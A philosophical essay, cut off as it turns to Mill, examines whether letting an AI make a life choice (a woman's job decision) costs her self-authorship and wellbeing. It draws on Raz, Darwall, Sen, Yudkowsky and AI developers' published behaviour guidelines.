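# Self-authorship as part of wellbeing when an AI would choose better

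## How to state the question and what to hold fixed

Self-authorship is the shaping of one's own life through successive choices. Philosophers mostly discuss it as personal autonomy, the political philosopher Joseph Raz's name for it, and most think it matters, but they disagree about why. Some hold that it is worth having because people who run their own lives tend to end up happier or harder to exploit. Others hold that a life is better for the person living it if she has made it herself, even when this brings no further benefit.

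The word "autonomy" was first used for Greek city-states that governed themselves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, it became a common way of describing persons only in the European Enlightenment. Even then, Immanuel Kant used it for the capacity of a rational will to give itself the moral law, not for personal choices such as a career or marriage. The modern debate about running one's own life owes more to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which never uses the word. Mill could argue on practical grounds that a person is usually the best judge of what will please her, so a parent or an official who chooses for her will probably choose badly. That argument would not apply to an AI that predicts her satisfaction better than she can, so the case for choosing one's own life would need other grounds.

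### Lena's two job offers

Lena is 31 and has two job offers: a research post in Vienna and a position with a water company in Rotterdam. On her own, she would choose Vienna. But she has an AI system that predicts better than she can how satisfied she will be with a decision, and she lets it decide. It accepts the Rotterdam job in her name. Nothing goes wrong, and ten years later she is satisfied with her life, more so than she would have been in Vienna. Is she still worse off in one respect, because her life is less of her own making?

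What Lena did is delegation: she let the AI settle the choice. Had she read its forecast, thought it over and then accepted Rotterdam, the choice would have been hers, and a well-informed one. (Her decision to delegate was also a choice of hers. That bears on how much self-authorship she lost, and it doesn't show that she lost none.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports four meanings that the philosopher Joel Feinberg found in the word "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. Lena's capacity is intact, and nobody violated her rights, since she asked for this. She has somewhat less of the actual condition, because one of the decisions that shaped her life was not hers. Personal autonomy comes in degrees, and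 a person can lack it in one matter while having it in general, like a smoker who runs the rest of her life well but cannot stop smoking.

Much of the philosophical literature is about when a desire is authentically a person's own, which is a different problem. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin gave the influential answer that a desire is hers if on reflection she wants to have it. We can grant that Lena's wants are her own, that Rotterdam suits them, and that she endorses her life there, but a person can endorse a life that somebody else arranged.

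### Wellbeing, and what could be part of it

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A life can be admirable or useful to others and still go badly for the person living it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that what is good for someone is what it would be rational to want for her, for her own sake, if one cared about her. So the question about Lena is whether a friend who cared about her, and knew how well Rotterdam would turn out, would still have some reason to wish she had chosen it herself.

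A constituent of wellbeing is part of a life's going well, whereas a means only causes it. Almost everyone would count money as a means. The two are easier to confuse in the case of self-authorship, and Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, distinguishes them by comparing two utilitarians. A follower of Jeremy Bentham, who thinks that only pleasant feeling is good in itself, can say that people choose well for themselves and even that they enjoy choosing. But on this view all the value lies in the pleasure, whether or not it came from choosing. Mill, as Darwall reads him, thinks that running one's own life is an ingredient of happiness. Bentham's follower and Mill could agree on every policy about letting people choose and still disagree about Lena.

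Theories of wellbeing differ on which things are constituents. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well for someone, so for them Lena's choosing matters if it feels good or leads to things that do.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or what she would want if she were well informed. On this view, choosing her own job is good for Lena if she wants to choose it. A long-standing problem is that people also want things that hardly affect their own lives. Darwall gives the example of environmentalists who work for effects that may come only long after they are dead. They care enormously about succeeding, but it is hard to believe that success would benefit them that much.

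Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Self-authorship may or may not be on the list, and a theorist who includes it should explain why.

Perfectionism holds that some ways of living are objectively better than others, and many perfectionists explain this by the development and use of human capacities. If the capacity to deliberate and choose is one of these, a life in which others do the choosing leaves that capacity unused. Liberal perfectionists such as Raz add that self-authorship is part of what makes a way of living better, and that politics may promote it.

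### Four meanings of "the AI chooses better"

With these theories in view, the claim that the AI chose better for Lena turns out to be four claims.

1. Rotterdam brings her more pleasure, and less pain, than Vienna would have.
2. Rotterdam gives her more of what she wants from a job and a city.
3. Rotterdam gives her more of the objective goods, leaving self-authorship aside.
4. Rotterdam gives her more wellbeing, with everything counted, self-authorship included if it belongs there.

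Suppose the AI chose better for Lena, where "better" means more wellbeing with everything counted. Then she cannot be worse off overall, and the definition already settles whether she would have been better off choosing for herself. She could still be worse off in one respect, which means having less of one constituent of wellbeing. Someone who leaves a close circle of friends for work she loves, for example, may have a better life overall with less friendship in it. But the size of Lena's loss would make no difference to the overall result, since the gain exceeds it by stipulation. To leave open whether she lost anything and whether the loss outweighs the gain, "better" has to mean more pleasure, more of what she wants, or more of the objective goods other than self-authorship.

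People often talk past one another because the question is open on some theories of wellbeing and closed on others. To a hedonist, more pleasure is more wellbeing, so once she hears that Lena has more pleasure in Rotterdam, asking whether Lena is better off looks confused. A desire theorist reacts the same way when told that Lena got more of what she wants. So does a theorist whose list of goods omits self-authorship, when told that Lena has more of everything on it. The question stays open only for people who think self-authorship could be a constituent of wellbeing over and above what the AI delivers. The dispute is therefore a substantive one about wellbeing, and defining "better" more carefully only stops either side from winning by definition.

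If Lena would have enjoyed deciding, or feels a pang at not having decided, those feelings count towards her total pleasure, and Rotterdam still comes out ahead after the AI has counted them. Her desire to choose for herself should be handled differently. If the AI includes it when working out how well each option satisfies her desires, it has already counted the loss, and there is nothing left to ask about. So that calculation should cover what she wants from the job, the colleagues, the flat and the city, and leave out any wish to have chosen them herself. The "satisfaction" that Lena's AI predicts can mean either feeling good or judging that one's life is going as one wants. For most purposes this ambiguity does no harm, provided nobody infers from "she is satisfied" that "her life contains everything that is good for her".

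### A fair test

Many things can go wrong when an AI chooses for someone, and most of them would trouble a hedonist like Bentham as much as a defender of autonomy like Raz. Testing whether self-authorship is itself part of wellbeing therefore requires comparing lives that are alike in the following ways.

- **AI errors.** The forecast about Rotterdam is correct. If it might not be, Lena has a reason to keep the decision as insurance, and people insure things they do not value for themselves.
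- **Manipulation.** The AI did not make its forecast come true by working on her preferences, and it hid nothing about Vienna. Independence from manipulation is on many accounts one half of self-rule. A manipulated Lena would have lost much more than one decision, and her satisfaction would be poor evidence of anything.
- **Loss of skill.** Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009), an essay by a writer on AI, contains the observation that some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong. A trust fund of a hundred million dollars leaves them things to do and little reason to do them. Lena, by stipulation, decides as ably at 41 as she would have done otherwise.
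- **Lessons learned from choosing.** People find out what they care about partly by choosing wrongly. Suppose that Lena learned as much about herself in Rotterdam by other routes.
- **Other people's opinion.** Her friends might think less of her for letting a machine pick her career, and she might mind. Suppose that they don't.

Each item on this list is important in real life, where nobody can hold any of them fixed. Together they could make a strong practical case for choosing one's own job even if self-authorship is not part of wellbeing, so it is a mistake to offer them as evidence that it is.

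A weakness of the stipulations is that people's reactions may not follow them. Someone can accept, for the sake of argument, that the AI never errs or manipulates, and still feel the unease that error and manipulation rightly provoke. A lingering sense that Lena has lost something is therefore modest evidence that she has. The evidence is stronger if that sense persists when the details are varied, and weaker if it fades as the AI becomes more familiar and the story less eerie.

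The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen offers a better comparison than Rotterdam against Vienna. His paper "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997) distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is only the final state of affairs, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how that state came about. In his book *The Idea of Justice* (2009), a man called Kim decides to stay at home one Sunday. In one version he simply stays. In another, thugs force him to stay by threatening him. Kim spends the day at home in both versions, so the culmination outcomes are the same, but hardly anyone would call the two Sundays equally good.

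Lena's case needs a matched pair of the same sort, with a second Lena who weighed the two offers and picked Rotterdam herself, and who has the same job, friends and satisfaction ten years on. The two differ only in who made the choice, so if the Lena who delegated is worse off, only self-authorship can explain it. The comparison with Vienna mixes any loss from delegating with a gain, so it is useful for weighing the two but not for finding out whether there is a loss at all.

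Much of what is wrong with Kim's second Sunday is the thugs' coercion and the fear it causes, neither of which Lena faced. Caring about the route also does not always favour choosing for oneself. In an example from Sen's 1997 paper, a guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host assigned him to it, but ashamed to rush over and take it. The culmination outcome is the same chair either way, but the comprehensive outcome is better when somebody else decides.

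### Losses that are not losses of wellbeing

Someone might conclude from the matched pair that the Lena who delegated has lost something, but it wouldn't follow that her wellbeing is lower. People can lose things that matter without their lives going worse for them, and two accounts of how this happens fit her case well.

One is Sen's. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures he distinguished a person's wellbeing from her agency, meaning her pursuit of the goals and values she has reason to hold, whether or not they benefit her. Someone who seeks her country's independence may succeed as an agent and ruin her health in the process. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) he also distinguished, within agency, between the things a person values coming about and their coming about through her own efforts. That could exactly describe Lena's loss, since she has a career she values but did not bring it about. On this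 view the loss is real and falls under agency, and her wellbeing may be unaffected.

Darwall makes a similar point when he separates what has personal value for someone from what benefits her. Lena may be devoted to having made her own way, much as the environmentalist is devoted to the forests of the next century. If so, not having made her own way is a loss by her own standards, and she has a reason to care about it that other people lack. This doesn't settle whether the loss makes her life go worse for her.

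Darwall's main argument concerns respect. Parents may overrule a small child who refuses a healthy food, and be guided by her welfare alone. Darwall then imagines the daughter in middle age, back in her parents' home, where they still urge her to eat her broccoli over her protests. They give full weight to how deciding for herself contributes to her wellbeing, and still conclude that she would be better off eating it. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be mistaken, but that it would hardly matter if they were right, because they have failed to recognise her authority to demand, within limits, that they leave such decisions to her. Paternalism of this kind, in his view, is "primarily a failure of respect", and only secondarily a bad estimate of what is good for someone.

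The broccoli parents considered everything that bears on their daughter's wellbeing, including her autonomy. They may have judged correctly what was best for her, and they still wronged her. So an argument that an AI should not take over people's choices can be sound without showing that anyone is worse off for it, even in one respect. Darwall suspects that the confusion between what benefits people and what they are entitled to decide is deep-seated. He conjectures that when economists and utilitarians moved from pleasure to preference satisfaction, they were drawn less by a new idea of what benefits people than by the thought that people have something like a vote in matters that concern them.

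If the AI had accepted Rotterdam behind Lena's back, she would have had a complaint that Darwall's account fully explains. In the actual case she asked, and a person can presumably waive a claim to decide for herself. If something still seems missing from her life, disrespect cannot explain it. The remaining candidates are Sen's agency, the personal value she puts on making her own way, or a constituent of wellbeing. Darwall does not rule out the last, since he grants that autonomy plays a role in an adult's wellbeing and mostly leaves it to others to say what that role is. Any argument that Lena is worse off has to show why the loss reduces her wellbeing and is not just something she could reasonably mind.

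### An AI that counts self-authorship

If self-authorship is a constituent of wellbeing, an AI that aimed at Lena's overall wellbeing would have to count it. The AI would weigh what she gains from Rotterdam against what she loses by not deciding for herself, and would leave the choice to her if the loss was larger. Yudkowsky identified a problem with this apparent solution in 2009, using an example about money instead of jobs.

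An AI forecasts that a person, left alone, will earn $999,750. Its aim is that she should have at least $1,000,000. It gives her $250 and leaves her to earn the rest. By one reckoning she made 99.975% of the money herself. By another she made no difference at all, because if she had been going to idle, the AI would have foreseen it and given her the whole million. Compare an AI that gives her a flat million whatever she is going to do:

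| What the AI does | She works as usual | She idles, and the AI foresaw it | What her work adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tops her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The more generous AI helps her four thousand times as much and leaves far more of the result to her. Yudkowsky leans toward this second way of counting, which he attributes to a desire not to be "optimized too hard" by an outside agent. He adds that deceiving her about the help would not satisfy that desire, because people can want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do.

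Yudkowsky also raises an objection to his own view. Suppose the AI gave the flat million because it had calculated that she would then finish with exactly $1,999,750, and that was the figure it wanted. The transfer and her work are the same, but now she seems to be a puppet again. Her self-authorship would depend on exactly how the AI reached its decision, which is an odd thing for the quality of her life to depend on. Yudkowsky accepts this oddity because he thinks it matters how a person's life reaches its outcome, whereas with a cure for cancer only the result matters. A commenter under the essay gave what looks like a better answer, which is to ignore the AI's reasoning and ask what it would have done had she worked more or less. That is a fact about the AI's behaviour that someone could in principle test.

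The same test shows how handing the choice back to Lena can be a sham. Suppose the AI returns a decision to her only when it predicts that she will choose what it would have chosen. She then makes those choices herself and feels like their author, but she ends up exactly where the AI would have put her. If she had been leaning towards Vienna, the AI would have kept the decision. To give her real authorship, the AI has to hand back some choices that she will get wrong by its own standard, and let the results stand.

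Yudkowsky tentatively proposed help in the form of improved rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own ends, with no further meddling. He observed that people do not pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, but learn how it works and build accordingly. For Lena, this might be a rule that the AI never settles a choice of job unless she asks it to. Under such a rule she will sometimes miss out on a better decade in Rotterdam, but the AI will not decide case by case how much of her life she may run.

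A fixed rule also avoids a trade that Darwall's account of respect forbids. An AI that tries to maximise self-authorship might take one of Lena's decisions from her today to save two next year. In Darwall's example, interfering with A would shock B into not interfering with C. If autonomy is simply a good to produce, you have no reason on balance to hold back, but you do have one if A has a claim against you.

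Developers have published rules on the matter, mostly of the stable kind. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that because the company values human autonomy, its models should not pursue humanity's benefit on their own view of the good. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is the capacity, the first of Feinberg's meanings, and Lena's capacity was never in danger. A model could improve her ability to choose and still make the choice for her. But CNA's *OpenAI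 says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the revised framework asks models to help users make their own decisions, which comes closer to the actual condition of self-government. It also reports OpenAI's admission that current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its counterpart a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters in her own life, and lists this separately from care for her wellbeing. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards her autonomy. This is almost exactly Darwall's claim to respect, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to a view on whether a woman who gives up her decisions has a worse life.

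Lena, though, asked the AI to decide. A right to settle one's own affairs plausibly includes the right to hand them over, so respecting her right may well mean deciding for her. Her request is a difficult case under OpenAI's values, which conflict here. Faithfulness to her intent favours accepting Rotterdam, while concern for her agency favours laying out both offers and waiting. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the new Spec with its predecessor line by line, complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

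## Raz's argument that a good life is partly self-made

The best-known argument that self-authorship is part of wellbeing comes from Joseph Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Most of the book is about politics, and in particular about why governments should leave people free. Raz's answer depends on a claim about individual lives: in a modern society, a life goes better for the person living it if she has partly made it herself. He defends this claim in chapters 12, 14 and 15. Simplified, the argument goes like this:

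1. Wellbeing consists mainly in success in worthwhile goals that a person has willingly made her own.
2. People can only have goals that their society gives them some way of pursuing.
3. In a society organised around individual choice, people have to choose and shape most of their worthwhile goals for themselves.
4. So in such a society, nobody's life goes well unless she is to a significant extent its author.
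5. To be its author she needs adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence from other people's wills, and she has to make use of them.
6. Being its author makes her life better only if she uses this authorship in pursuit of something good.

Lena lives in such a society, and both her job offers were good. If Raz is right, it seems choosing between them would have been worth something to her, whichever she took.

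### Success in goals of one's own

Raz (2004), in *The role of well-being*, summed up his theory of wellbeing as the "wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals". The goals have to be valuable, so feeling satisfied isn't enough. Adam Gearey, in the University of London's *How to Live a Life*, recalls Raz's comparison of a gambler with a livestock farmer. Raz thinks the farmer has the better life, even if the gambler is successful, because the gambler puts his efforts into something he wrongly believes is worthwhile.

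The goals also have to be the person's own. Van Ackeren (2014), in *Putting the Central Conflict to Rest*, collects the passages where Raz explains this. Some things, such as being well fed and warm, are good for people whatever their goals. But most things that make a person's life go well do so because she cares about them, and what she cares about can even outweigh her biological needs. If a doctor works through an epidemic and accepts that this may shorten her life, Raz would say that losing those years does not reduce her wellbeing.

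By this standard Lena is doing well. She thinks supplying a city with clean water is worthwhile, she is good at it, and she does it willingly. Raz says that people have "adopted, or endorsed" the goals that count, and Lena has endorsed hers. He doesn't say she must have picked them from a list, and he thinks people rarely acquire their largest goals that way. He calls these comprehensive goals. They include a marriage or a career, and they involve many kinds of activity and affect an important part of life. Van Ackeren reports that Raz thinks people take them up through habituation rather than explicit deliberation. Someone learns to be an engineer by spending years among engineers, and Lena could do this in Rotterdam however she got the job. So Raz's theory of wellbeing does not, on its own, show that she lost anything by delegating.

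The philosopher Roger Crisp criticised the theory in 1997 for giving too large a role to a person's own goals and too small a role to whatever makes an activity good. Suppose playing the cello is good for someone. Raz would explain this partly by the fact that she has made it her goal. Crisp would look first to what makes playing the cello worth doing. If he is right, an AI could improve Lena's life simply by filling it with worthwhile activities, and it would matter less whether she had made them her goals.

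Raz's best reply is that a person's goals determine which of the many valuable things bear on how her life goes, but do not make worthless things valuable. Suppose two colleagues work on the same pipeline, one because she cares about it and the other for the salary. If the pipeline succeeds, it is natural to think that its success improves the first colleague's life in a way that it does not improve the second's, although the pipeline is equally good in both cases. Raz can also accept that some goods do not depend on anyone's goals. He already accepts this about food and warmth, and about the ability to take up new goals, which he considers valuable whether or not the person wants it.

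Crisp's other main objection is that Raz overrates activity and underrates passivity. Plenty of good things just come to people, such as their parents' love or a warm evening by the sea. A follower of Raz can answer that people take part in many of these goods. A child who is loved is in a relationship, and a person who enjoys a concert is paying attention. But it's a stretch to say this of every passive good, and Crisp seems right that things that merely happen to someone can make their life better. That makes it harder to argue that Lena's job is worth less to her because it came to her. A life made up entirely of things that came to her might still lack something, but Lena's life isn't like that, since she has been active in Rotterdam for ten years.

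### What it takes to be part author

The argument therefore depends mainly on what Raz says about autonomy. He describes an autonomous person as "part author of his own life", and only part author because nobody chooses their parents or first language. He has in mind people who control their lives to some degree through decisions they make along the way, and who may change direction several times, rather than someone who draws up a plan at eighteen and carries it out.

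Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains that Raz uses "autonomy" both for this achievement and for the capacity to bring it about. Raz thinks the capacity is valuable only because using it is valuable, and he judges whether a life is autonomous by how it came to be what it is. Two lives with the same contents can differ in this respect, as Lena's would if she had delegated the choice instead of picking Rotterdam herself. A theorist who identifies autonomy with a set of rights will care mostly about the capacity, and will consider Lena's life autonomous whatever she does with her rights, as long as nobody has violated them.

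The capacity has three conditions. One is that the person has certain mental abilities, including the ability to reason, plan and know something about herself. Raz doesn't describe these in much detail, but his example of a drifter shows what can go wrong. He "drifts through life unawares", deceiving himself about his situation, and is surprised when he finds out too late what has become of his hopes. He may have had good options and no interference from others, but Raz says that his life is not his own.

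She also needs an adequate range of options, and Raz uses two imaginary cases to explain what counts as adequate. The Man in the Pit is trapped with enough food to live on, and he can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Any of her decisions might kill her, and she can never think about anything except how to escape. Both make decisions all day and may be excellent at it, but neither is autonomous, because the man's options are all trivial and the woman can only do what keeps her alive. Raz concludes that people need both small choices and choices with lasting consequences, that the options should vary enough to exercise the body, the mind and the imagination, and that the need to protect the life one already has should not dictate most decisions. If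 a pianist must obey someone who threatens to break his fingers, his options are inadequate, even though he could have a satisfactory life without the piano.

The remaining condition is independence, by which Raz means freedom from coercion and manipulation. This is a separate requirement from having options, because a manipulator can leave all of someone's options in place and still subject her will to his. Similarly, a landslide and a gang that block the same road leave a traveller with the same options, but only the gang invades her autonomy. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, quotes Raz's explanation that autonomy is "in part a social ideal", because independence is one of the proper relations between people.

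It's not obvious how this applies to an AI. Raz was writing about people, and an AI that pursues aims of its own would resemble the gang more than the landslide. But Lena's AI, by stipulation, did not manipulate her, and she had the necessary mental abilities and two good options. So she met all three of Raz's conditions but made little use of them on this occasion. Whatever she lost was part of the achievement of autonomy, which Raz thinks gives the capacity for autonomy its value.

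### Options of which none is best

Raz believes that two good options are often incommensurable, which means that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. In those cases nobody, including an AI, could make a better choice between them. This is part of his answer to a defender of delegation who asks why it should matter who makes a choice if the AI makes it better.

Raz has a test that distinguishes options that can't be compared from options that are equally good. Suppose that Lena knows all about both jobs and can't say that either is better. The institute in Vienna then offers her another €500 a year, which makes its offer clearly better than before. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, Vienna would now be the better choice, and she should take it. If it seems absurd that €500 could decide this, the original offers were probably not equal. A research career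 and a career in public works are good in different ways, and Raz thinks there is often no common scale on which to compare them. Penner adds that people have no reason to regret this, since nobody can realise all the values there are and many different lives are good ones.

When options are incommensurable, an AI can't find the best one because there isn't one. It may well be right that Lena will be more satisfied in Rotterdam, but for Raz satisfaction is one consideration among several, so the forecast doesn't make Rotterdam the better choice overall. The AI can still be very useful. It might discover that the institute in Vienna is about to lose its funding, or that Lena would fail at the work there. Since wellbeing depends on success, Raz should take such forecasts seriously. The AI might also rule out a third job that is worse than both in every way. Several good options may still remain,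 and the AI has no special expertise in choosing among them.

Lena has none either. If neither job is better, she won't get a worse result by letting the AI pick or by tossing a coin. Making the choice herself might not have been much of an achievement either. *Beyond Rationalism* quotes Raz's description of an opponent, the rationalist, who thinks that people could not understand their own choices among incommensurable options. Such a choice would seem to them "something that happens to them rather than something they do". If the rationalist were right, Lena would give up very little by letting the AI choose.

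Raz replies that reasons usually make an option worth choosing without requiring anyone to choose it. Lena has a good reason to go to Vienna, namely the research. If she goes, she acts for that reason, and there is no mystery about why she went. She also had a good reason to go to Rotterdam, and it was up to her which reason to act on. This is where people's lives come to differ in ways that they themselves are responsible for. (Robert Nozick located individuality in much the same place, as Wall notes in *Autonomy and Options*.)

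People also create new reasons by choosing. At 31, Lena had no particular reason to learn Dutch. Committing to Rotterdam gave her one, along with reasons to stay through a bad year and to turn down an offer that would have tempted her earlier. In a passage Penner quotes, Raz compares decisions to promises because both open some options by closing others. Nobody could write a symphony if she reconsidered every morning whether to be a composer. The commitment has to be genuine, because someone who drops a project at the first difficulty has hardly chosen it.

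The philosopher David Enoch examines Raz's account in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) and finds it unclear how a decision gives someone reasons. On a modest reading, it does so by changing the circumstances. Lena has signed a contract and her colleagues rely on her, so the ordinary reasons for keeping contracts and not letting colleagues down now apply. When the AI accepted the job, it changed the same circumstances and gave her the same reasons. On a more ambitious reading, the decision itself gives her a reason even if nothing else has changed. An AI could not do that for her, since only Lena can commit herself.

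But even on the ambitious reading, she could commit herself on the day she arrived in Rotterdam, and she presumably did. Most of the reasons that have guided her since may be as much her own making as if she had picked the job herself. She did lose some authorship, because the AI determined what she had the chance to commit herself to, but she lost less than the phrase "the AI chose her career" suggests.

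### Only in pursuit of the good

Raz thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. He even says that choosing something bad autonomously makes a life worse than falling into it would have. It follows that people lose nothing of value when they lose bad options. Burra gives the example of someone who is unable to be cruel to animals. She has one option fewer, but her autonomy is no less valuable.

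This gives an AI a lot of room. Suppose Lena had had a third offer, from a company that defrauds pensioners, and the AI had deleted it before she saw it. In Raz's view this would not have cost her any self-authorship worth having. If she had been about to accept it, then the AI would have spared her a bad decade at no price in valuable autonomy. (It doesn't follow that anybody may use force to keep people away from bad options. In the chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), Raz argues that the law should coerce people only to prevent harm.)

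Enoch thinks both claims are too strong. He argues that autonomy can have value even when people don't use it for the good, and that bad options can matter. If two people waste their thirties on gambling, one by choice and the other because a friend steered him into it, many people would say that the first at least made his own mistakes. As for bad options, if an AI has made it impossible for an accountant to embezzle, her honesty is no longer much evidence of her character. Crisp had already suggested in 1997 that autonomy and wellbeing depend less on morality than Raz supposes.

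Raz has a decent reply to the gambling example. The friend who steered the second gambler wronged him, and this may be all that people respond to when they prefer the first gambler's decade. If the second gambler had taken up gambling with nobody steering him, it is less clear that his decade would have been worse than the first gambler's. The accountant example is harder for Raz to answer. He could say that she will have plenty of other opportunities to be dishonest, so she does not need this one. That is true of most people now, but it would be less true of someone whose AI removed every bad option from her life, and in that case Enoch's criticism looks right to me.

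Since Vienna and Rotterdam are both good, Raz and Enoch can agree about Lena. They disagree about an AI that steps in only when someone is about to make a bad mistake. For Raz, such an AI takes away nothing that was good for that person. If Enoch is right, it takes away something good, although preventing the mistake may well be worth the loss.

### Prospering in a society of choosers

Raz's argument that people need autonomy to have good lives rests on the kind of society they live in. People can't pursue a goal without what he calls social forms, meaning the practices and shared understandings that make the goal possible. A woman can design buildings on her own, but she can't be an architect in a society that has no such profession. Raz thinks social forms in modern societies are mostly built around individual choice. People are expected to find their own work, friends and partners. He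 concludes that for people in such a society "there is no choice but to be autonomous", since they can't prosper in any other way.

Thomas Nagel, reviewing *Ethics in the Public Domain* for the London Review of Books, points out that Raz does not think a good life always requires the individual freedom of choice typical of modern liberal cultures. People have lived well in societies where their parents arranged their marriages and they inherited their trades.

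However, this argument leaves open whether autonomy is part of wellbeing or only something people need to get on in a modern society. In a town without buses or trains, nobody can prosper without driving, but driving isn't part of wellbeing. Raz could answer that choice, unlike driving, is often part of the goal itself. Two people who became friends because they liked each other have something they would lack if someone had assigned them to each other. The same is plausible for marriage as most people in Europe now understand it, but less plausible for jobs. Lena can be a complete water engineer without having chosen to be one. If the AI had picked her husband instead of her job, this answer would give more reason to think she had lost something.

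Raz's premises also do not imply that every further decision Lena makes herself would improve her life. He argues that people need to be authors of their lives to a significant extent. Lena chose her studies, her friends and her previous jobs, and she has made many choices in Rotterdam, so she may well be author enough to prosper. Raz would probably say that some decisions count for much more than others. Gearey quotes him as finding it unacceptable that people should have no influence over their occupation or their friends. But Lena had some influence over her occupation, since she trained for it, applied for the job and could have resigned.

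If delegation became normal, Raz's argument would no longer show that someone in Lena's position was missing anything. In 2060, say, most people might let an AI decide where they work and live, and few would think this odd. Children wouldn't grow up expecting to choose a career, and employers wouldn't ask applicants why they wanted the job. People would still have worthwhile goals, pursue them willingly and often succeed. By Raz's own reasoning, they could prosper without making these choices themselves, just as people once did in societies with arranged marriages.

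A Razian might object that this would still be a society organised around choice, because people could choose to delegate and would need autonomy to decide what to hand over and when to take it back. That fairly describes a society in which people delegate now and then and reconsider, but not one in which they hand over most things at twenty and never think about it again. Raz's argument gives no reason to regard the second society as worse for its members.

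Custom also affects how much a particular choice means. Burra reports Raz's view that some choices have come to symbolize a person's standing as someone who runs her own life, and that these choices can vary from country to country. Choosing a career has that meaning in many places today, though it could lose it. Van Ackeren quotes Raz's remark that when people depart from the shared forms, how far they have departed becomes the most significant thing about their situation. For now, this applies to Lena, whose AI chose her career while her friends all chose their own.

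Crisp thinks that Raz exaggerates the importance of social forms in general. If he is right, this part of the argument is weaker even for the present. But dropping social forms would not strengthen the case for self-authorship, because Raz uses them to explain why people need it. Anyone who claims that the people of 2060 are worse off needs a reason that does not depend on custom, such as one about human nature or the value of choosing as such.

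### When to follow someone who knows better

Raz also has a theory of when people should let someone else's judgement replace their own. He developed it for governments. Philosophers call it the service conception of authority because it holds that an authority has to serve the people who follow it. The basic idea is that following someone is justified if it helps you do what you already had reason to do. A patient with an infection has reason to take the right drug. If she is more likely to take it by following her doctor than by reading up on the infection herself, she should follow her doctor.

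Raz thinks the authority's verdict should then replace the person's own assessment. To see why, suppose Lena faces a hundred yes-or-no decisions about money, of which the AI gets 80 right and she gets 60 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in about 44 cases, and the AI will be right in 32 of them. She will get 60 right if she overrules it whenever they disagree, and 80 if she never does. Checking its verdicts against her own opinion helps only if she can tell which 12 it got wrong.

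Raz's theory of authority allows for matters on which a person should decide for herself even though someone else would decide better. *The Problem of Authority* (Raz 2006) restated the theory with two conditions. The first is that the person would conform better to the reasons that apply to her by following the authority than by not following it. This condition alone might seem to justify handing over almost everything to a sufficiently good AI, and critics have long complained that Raz's theory justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) discusses two versions of that complaint. The second condition, which Raz calls the independence condition, is that it is better to conform to reason on the matter than to decide for oneself. Despite its name, this condition is not the same as independence from coercion and manipulation.

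Whether Lena's AI meets the condition about conforming to reasons depends on what the two jobs were like. If she would have failed in Vienna, or if the work there was much less worthwhile, she conformed better to her reasons by letting the AI decide. If the jobs were incommensurable, she had sufficient reason for either and would have conformed to her reasons whichever she took. The AI could not improve on that, so it would not meet the condition. Her greater satisfaction in Rotterdam changes this result only if satisfaction was her main reason for taking a job.

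If the AI passes that test, the independence condition requires comparing how much better it decides with how much it matters that Lena decide for herself. Most people would say that deciding for herself matters little when she is choosing a pension fund or health insurance. Given what Raz says about occupations in *The Morality of Freedom*, a career is a much better candidate for something people should decide themselves. But the condition includes no method for making the comparison. It also isn't evidence that self-authorship is part of wellbeing, because it assumes that deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than getting the better decision, without explaining why. Darwall, for example, could accept the condition and explain it in terms of respect.

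Raz holds that people must be able to know whether an authority meets his conditions, and Placani (2021) doubts that this is feasible. Lena can check the AI's record to see how often people were as satisfied as it predicted, but she couldn't learn from any such record how much making the decision herself is worth.

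## Other perfectionist arguments, from Mill to Wall

Raz's argument has little force against the imagined society of 2060, where delegation is normal, because it depends partly on custom. Other perfectionists connect self-authorship to something less changeable, such as the capacities humans share. If one of them is right, people could lose something by delegating even where everybody does it.

### Mill on exercising one's judgement

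Mill titled the third chapter of *On Liberty* "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being". He credits its central idea to Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman, who held that the proper aim of a human life is to develop one's powers into a harmonious whole, and that this requires freedom and a variety of situations. The book's epigraph, also from Humboldt, is about the importance of human development "in its richest diversity".

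The chapter gives several arguments for letting people live in their own way, and only some of them fail against a well-informed AI. Mill gives three reasons not to simply follow custom, which was the main source of ready-made answers about how to live. Custom may rest on too little experience, or on experience that people have misread. It may be sound in general but wrong for someone with an unusual character or unusual circumstances. And even if a custom is good and suits a person, following it merely because it is the custom does not develop the qualities that distinguish human beings.

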